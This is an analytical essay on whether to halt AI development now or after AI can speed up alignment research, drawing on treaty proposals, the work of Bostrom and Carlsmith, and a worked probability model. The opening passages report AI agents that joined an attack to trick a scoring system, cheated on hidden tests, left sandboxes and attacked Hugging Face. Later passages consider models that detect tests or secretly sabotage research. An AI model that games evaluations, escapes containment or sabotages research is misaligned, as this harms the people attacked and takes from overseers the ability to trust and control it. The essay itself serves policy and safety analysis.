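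Greenblatt (2026), a co-author from Redwood Research, writes in his summary that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week in July, so they don't claim that their account is complete.

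Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for their second attempt, where it reported its negative results honestly. A model can therefore be a conscientious assistant in one setting and join a break-in in another. Chen and colleagues also saw cheating, on a much smaller scale. They had used the operating system to keep the hidden test out of the agents' reach instead of trusting them to leave it alone. They admit that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught.

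A laboratory that wants to run thousands of agents on alignment therefore has to spend some of the time they save on containing them. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions, and it did much less reinforcement learning while researchers adapted.

### What each line would have left

**The 2023 letter.** Researchers would have kept GPT-4, and the neuron study is the best evidence of how useful it was for alignment research. A six-month pause would have done little except delay their access to stronger models by half a year. If the pause had lasted until laboratories could show safety beyond a reasonable doubt, researchers might still not have the agents of 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how well GPT-4 would do with the tools and team structure that Chen and colleagues gave to Opus 4.8.

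If PauseAI's treaty had started in October 2024, researchers would have had somewhat better models than GPT-4, but nothing close to Opus 4.6. There is little direct evidence on what models of that period could do for alignment research. The permit system could be a bigger obstacle than the line itself. PauseAI's agency would step in at one billion parameters, and all the small models that Chen and colleagues retrained are larger than that. If retraining counts as a training run, each of their 1,601 half-hour attempts might have needed approval. The agency could issue one permit for a whole project, but the proposal would have to specify this.

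The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty would hardly have affected these experiments. The signing date matters much more. A treaty signed in November 2025 would have kept Claude Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6, which did so well on weak-to-strong supervision. It is unknown whether Opus 4.5 could have done the same work, but Wen and colleagues published their code, so anyone with access to both models could test this. A treaty signed in December 2026 would keep every released model mentioned here.

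The whitelist could hinder larger trials, such as the one in Anthropic's own training system where Wen and colleagues found that their agents' method didn't carry over. The research ban raises another difficulty, because the same agents and software would search for ways to make models more capable if somebody replaced the tests for deception with tests of programming ability. The computing would look the same, so an inspector would have to check what the agents were optimising.

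Under the slowdown in *AI 2027*, researchers would have had every model in these experiments and, later, much stronger ones. But the scenario has AI do most of the intellectual work, including on problems without a score, where Opus 4.8 did badly. The team in the story reads Safer-1's reasoning to catch deliberate sabotage of alignment research, but nobody has measured how well people can do this with a strong model. The agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating mostly didn't hide it.

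Read literally, the Statement on Superintelligence would not have restricted any alignment research so far. On the precautionary reading, it might have made Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 illegal, because one AI was training a slightly stronger one with little human involvement, even though the purpose was to make it safer.

The literal reading also lets capabilities researchers use the same agents, so it matters whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as other AI research. Nobody has published that comparison, and OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment will improve more slowly, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

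## Should a halt come before or after AI can do useful alignment research?

As of late 2026, AI systems can do some alignment research, mainly the kind that a test can score. A halt now would freeze AI while it can help with part of the work. The alternative is to continue until AI can help with most of it, and halt then.

Most people in this debate think misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. They disagree about what might go wrong in the meantime and how much a stronger AI would help.

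### MIRI's case for stopping early

Scher and colleagues' argument for an early halt depends on four claims:

1. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities.
2. Once a model can do much of AI research, governments have to police its use as well as its training.
3. The longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to check that everyone has stopped.
4. The first human-level AIs may be neither aligned nor able to work out how to align superintelligence.

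There is good evidence that dangerous abilities are hard to predict, but that alone isn't enough to decide when a government should halt development. A developer could train slightly stronger models one at a time, testing each, so that any overshoot would be small. This works only if the tests are reliable and harmless, but models increasingly recognise tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

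The claim about policing use is weaker now that AI speeds up AI research, because a government that stopped development tomorrow would have to monitor how people ran existing models anyway. But the burden grows as models become more capable. If inspectors miss a large data centre that is using today's models to find better algorithms, the owner might gain a few months of progress in one month. With a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, the owner could gain about four years.

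Delay makes inspection harder as chips spread, but it could also make governments more willing to inspect. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, expects political will to change as AI starts to transform the world and direct evidence of danger builds up. There is already some sign of this in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post written after the Hugging Face attack, which calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". But anyone who waits for a warning is betting that it will be survivable. Carlsmith also hopes that AI labour will provide new ways to enforce a halt, but he thinks it will help less with this than with technical research, because a halt depends on what people and institutions decide.

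Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon. They suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so that a full halt is ready when leaders want one. Although they propose an early halt, it may therefore not begin until much stronger models are in use.

### Would early human-level AI solve alignment?

The claim that early human-level AI won't solve alignment matters most here, because if it's wrong, delaying the halt could save decades of work. OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team set out to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team has made it a priority. Scher and colleagues concede that this "might work" if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than the field is today, but they had seen no such plan in public.

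They doubt that an AI weak enough to be safe could solve the alignment problem quickly. They also think people are unlikely to get useful research from an early AGI, whether by aligning it or by controlling it.

Supporters of automated alignment reply that each model has to align only a slightly more capable successor, which then does the same, so no model has to solve superintelligence in one go. This makes each step easier but requires many steps. If each handover had a 95% chance of passing on the right aims, and errors were never caught later, ten handovers would all succeed about 60% of the time. A later model might catch an earlier mistake, but it might also inherit the mistake and fail to recognize it.

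*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies are too confident in their plan to have AI do alignment research. They turn to AI because they don't expect to solve alignment themselves, so they are proposing to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has ever used. That is a fair reason for caution, but people regularly use machines to solve problems they can't solve by hand. For example, a mathematician can check a computer's proof more easily than she could have found it. The plan is reasonable to the extent that alignment research is also easier to check than to do.

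Lermen (2025), in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, argues that it mostly doesn't. He was answering the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks sudden leaps in AI now look unlikely, and who therefore expects a period when people can use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next models. Lermen points out that a slow takeoff is only one of the things that have to go right:

- AI has to become good at alignment research well before it becomes dangerous.
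- People need to know what to ask it for, with results they can verify.
- The problem has to be one that a lot of competent work can solve.
- The leading companies have to spend the time on alignment, and nobody else can build something dangerous first.

Lermen thinks AI will speed up capabilities research earlier than alignment research because capabilities results are easier to specify and check, and gives chip design and faster matrix multiplication as examples. One commenter answered that this is a reason to start automating alignment sooner, since companies will automate AI research at full speed whatever alignment researchers do, and holding back would only leave alignment further behind. Lermen agreed that independent researchers can use AI on subproblems such as interpretability. The commenter's argument is a good answer for researchers deciding what to work on today, but it gives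 a government no reason to let the companies continue.

Lermen compares alignment to an excavation site that might be all sand, which people with enough shovels can clear, or might have bedrock underneath. Human-level AI would add a lot of labour, but if the remaining problem needs a few deep insights, a laboratory could run a million copies and still be stuck. The agents that beat human researchers in Anthropic's experiments mostly improved published methods, so their results don't show how much of alignment more labour can solve. If deep insights are needed, people would have to find them themselves during an early halt, and the halt would need to last as long as that takes.

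Another commenter agreed with Lermen's conclusion but thought he had attacked a weak version of the plan. They argued that a fair test should assume a company that is really trying and has a lead it can use. Even then, they expected checking the research to be the bottleneck, because training would reward work that looks good to experts. The AI would get better at looking right, and experts would need longer to find the errors. The commenter guessed that AI was unlikely to make alignment research more than three times as fast and might even slow it down if bad results got through.

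Better checking tools could raise that limit. The reply in the thread mentioned probes, which read a model's internal activity and flag claims it has probably made up. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers also raised many of the right objections to the failed papers. But that study had human experts who knew the right answer, and nobody knows the right answers to the hardest alignment questions.

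### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, summarised a debate among people who all believed AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether to pause it. None of them would defend a simple six-month pause, although many had signed the open letter that asked for one. One alternative, which Alexander called the "surgical pause", puts the halt just before AI becomes dangerous. Alignment researchers would learn more in six months then than in six months in 2023, because they would have more advanced AIs to experiment on.

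Under the surgical pause proposal, the pause should also last as long as the leader can hold off without losing its lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. A single company could do this by using up its lead, without waiting for a treaty.

The weakness of pausing just before AI becomes dangerous is that nobody knows exactly when that will be or how large the lead over competitors is. Supporters advise caution about both, which makes the pause earlier and shorter. The lead is also small, around six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

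Alexander raised another doubt himself. The few alignment researchers he had asked told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If researchers haven't yet learned most of what they can from existing models, getting a better model to study is no reason to delay a halt. This objection is weaker against the newer argument that a stronger model could do the research as well as be its subject.

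Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns the argument into a mathematical model. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an expected 1,400 years. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy whenever the chance *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

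(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom recommends some delay when waiting makes the launch safer. In his main model, the best plan is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research goes at a moderate pace until AGI exists. Researchers can then study the real system, run it under constraints and use it as an assistant, so progress is very fast for weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then returns to the old pace for several years and eventually slows to a crawl. In some cases it is even worth speeding up development before AGI to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

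The conclusion depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes. It also requires that people can keep the finished system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's models left their sandboxes more than once in 2026. In another version of the model, he adds safety tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. A system that detected the tests and tried to pass would pass more often.

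Counting only existing people also makes a big difference. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission, so he also considers the harm delay would do to civilisation. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

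He adds one reason to stop earlier. If AI makes biological weapons easier to create, each year of a halt that begins after that point is more dangerous than each year of one that begins before it.

### Is there a good moment to stop?

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" that a later halt could target. In this range of ability, AI systems can radically improve safety research and the other things that make AI development safer, but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure the sweet spot will be usable, and he especially doubts that it would last long.

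*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes a related objection, that there will be no buffer between the first expert AI scientist and the point when companies use AI agents in high-stakes jobs everywhere. Many companies in many countries are improving AI at the same time, and its abilities are uneven. People may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. On this view, AI will help safety researchers a lot, but also capabilities researchers, and there will be no obvious day to stop.

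This is a strong objection to expecting a sweet spot to appear by itself. Governments could still create one by holding AI at a useful level, as the AI Futures Project's recommended Plan A would do for about five years. But they would have to agree on the level in advance, because by the time everyone could see that AI had reached it, the most advanced companies would probably be past it.

### Does an early halt favour careless developers?

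Another argument for waiting is that a long halt does its own damage. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) predicted that a pause would help the least careful developers. Researchers who cared little about safety would move to companies in countries that hadn't paused, or work for them from home. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Legal ones would exploit loopholes, for example by training models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. Safety research would need official approval, which would slow it down.

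She opposes a pause at any date, so only her objections about problems that worsen with time favor a later halt over an earlier one. Chips get cheaper and smaller each year, which makes a long halt harder to enforce. Countries outside the halt catch up, so it can last only so long.

She also worries that when the pause ends, AI would improve in one jump instead of many small steps. Computing power would keep accumulating while nobody was allowed to use it for large training runs, which researchers call a compute overhang, and companies would then use all of it at once. If companies kept buying enough chips for the usual fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the first run after a two-year pause could be 25 times as large as the last one before it.

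Companies that couldn't train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, though they would still want some to run existing models. A treaty can also reduce the overhang by raising the limit in small steps. Belrose expects politics to prevent this, because governments that see rivals catching up will want to remove the limit quickly. A halt that covers only some countries does face that danger. If the agreement covers every country that matters, no outside rival can catch up, and the overhang depends mainly on how gradually the parties raise the limit.

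Belrose thinks a global agreement would be worse, because the powers needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Alexander finds this implausible, since global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or don't comply. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more authoritarian, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

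Carlsmith uses a simple race between two countries to show why rivals might hold back. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and puts it ahead if things go well. If it expects its rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so it will probably hold back as well. Each country does best by copying the other, so a credible promise could be enough to keep both slow. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who puts the risk at 1% would rush whatever the rival did.

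### Stopping for a month

Another proposal would have the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", when AI begins to speed up technological development enormously. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached the agreed threshold, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic data. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

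The halt should come late enough for politicians to see what is about to happen and for AI to help them think it through, but before AI is likely to take over or one country has become far more powerful than the rest. A month-long halt would do little for alignment. Even if AI made alignment research five times as fast, the halt would add only five months' worth of work.

A month may be too long for a leading country whose rivals are only weeks behind, and far too short to draft that many treaties. Supporters expect the leading country to have more than a month's lead, and say most of the drafting could happen beforehand. The convention could also extend the pause, so a commitment of one month could begin a longer halt. But the plan depends on the panel to declare at the right time that the threshold has been reached, and on a government to keep its promise when it has the most to gain from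 breaking it.

### Positions in between

One compromise is to keep running existing models but train no stronger ones. MIRI's draft does this in effect, and so does the first stage of Plan A. Researchers would keep the best assistant available on the day of signing, and nobody would have to trust a model that hasn't been built. Without further training, researchers could still make that assistant more useful by writing better software for running experiments, dividing work among copies and checking results. But the same software would help people build stronger AI. Inspectors would have to restrict it or accept some acceleration, and MIRI's research ban leans towards restriction.

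The other main compromise is to hold AI at a chosen level of ability. This assumes ability can be measured on one scale, which a comment on *AI for AI safety* called an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. A model may be superhuman at finding security holes but mediocre at judging whether an experiment answers a question. Researchers who want AI help with alignment would set the limit high enough to get good judgement, by which point the model might be extremely dangerous at hacking. The limit would have to set a separate ceiling for each of several abilities, and companies would have to show that they could train one ability without the others. Carlsmith is open to steering AI towards narrower or less independent systems in this way, but expects the trade-offs to be harder than advocates hope.

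Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at every level of AI development, with a way to earn permission to move to the next. He thinks it's misleading to picture one long pause during which researchers solve alignment. If unapproved projects were catching up, the authorities could relax the standard somewhat, because holding back would then improve safety less. This approach can follow what people learn about the risks better than a date fixed in advance, but it needs a competent body to judge each step, and rivals would constantly press that body to approve. Carlsmith accepts that this may be too complicated at first, and that a plain ban could still be worth having if the danger were extreme.

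Another option is to limit who may use a new model. A commenter on Lermen's post was considering a "Responsible Automation Policy", which would slow the move from training a model to using it inside the company. Anthropic's 14-day rule does something similar, but it gives alignment research a head start of only two weeks per model. The wait would have to be much longer to change whether AI helps alignment or capabilities research first.

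### A worked example

To illustrate how these arguments interact, suppose researchers without AI would need 20 more years to learn how to align superintelligence. That number is invented, and nobody knows the true one. *How hard a problem is alignment* includes a guess that 10 to 20% of the work is done, which would leave four to nine times as much as people have done so far.

Compare two halts. Each lasts until the research is finished.

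- The early halt starts now. Existing models double the speed of alignment research, so the 20 years of work take 10. Each year there is a 4% chance that the agreement collapses.
- The later halt starts in two years. Until then, each year carries a 5% chance that people lose control of AI. Research continues at double speed, so 16 years of work remain when the halt begins. By then AI makes research five times as fast, and the halt lasts 3.2 years. The agreement still has a 4% chance of collapsing each year, and the stronger model adds a 3% chance of losing control, which makes 7% in total.

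The chance of finishing the work before anything goes wrong is:

- early halt: 0.96^10 = 66%
- later halt: 0.95^2 × 0.93^3.2 = 72%

Waiting wins by a small margin. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | Early halt | Later halt |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 66% | 72% |
| the later AI makes research 3 times as fast instead of 5 | 66% | 61% |
| the later AI makes research 20 times as fast | 66% | 85% |
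| the agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year | 90% | 79% |
| the agreement has an 8% chance of collapsing each year | 43% | 62% |
| the chance of losing control before the later halt is 10% a year | 66% | 64% |
| there is a 10% chance that the later AI secretly spoils the research | 66% | 64% |
| better software lets existing models triple the speed of research | 76% | 74% |

The result reverses, favouring a halt now, when the later AI's speed-up falls below about 3.8. The commenter's guess of at most three times would therefore favour stopping now, while Safer-1's multiplier of 20 in *AI 2027* would strongly favour waiting. The stability of the agreement matters about as much. If its yearly chance of collapse is below roughly 3%, governments can accept a long halt and have little reason to take risks for a shorter one.

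The result also reverses in favor of the early halt if there is more than about a 7% chance that the stronger model sabotages the research and nobody notices. That chance depends on how likely a human-level model is to scheme and how likely people are to miss it. If half of such models schemed and people caught six out of seven, the later halt would just about break even. The example also assumes that the later halt happens. The same 7% margin applies to that assumption, so a 10% chance that companies or governments refuse to stop when AI is most valuable would also make the early halt better. An early halt has a political problem too, since nobody has agreed to one.

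The model is crude in ways that favour one side or the other. It is unfair to the longer halt because it treats an agreement that collapses after nine years as a total failure, although researchers would have done most of the work by then. It also ignores deaths from other causes. The early halt ends almost five years after the later one, and about 60 million people die each year, so if AI improved medicine as much as Bostrom hopes, the extra wait would mean nearly 300 million preventable deaths. Finally, the model assumes that AI labour can replace human labour on every part of the problem. The last part might be so hard that even the later AI would barely speed it up, however impressive it is on everything else.

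Better software also favours the early halt, without requiring a stronger model. Tripling the speed of research with existing models would give the early halt a 76% chance, higher than the later halt has with a much stronger AI in the original example. Researchers could test now whether current models can do that, by timing teams with and without them on alignment problems that have no score.
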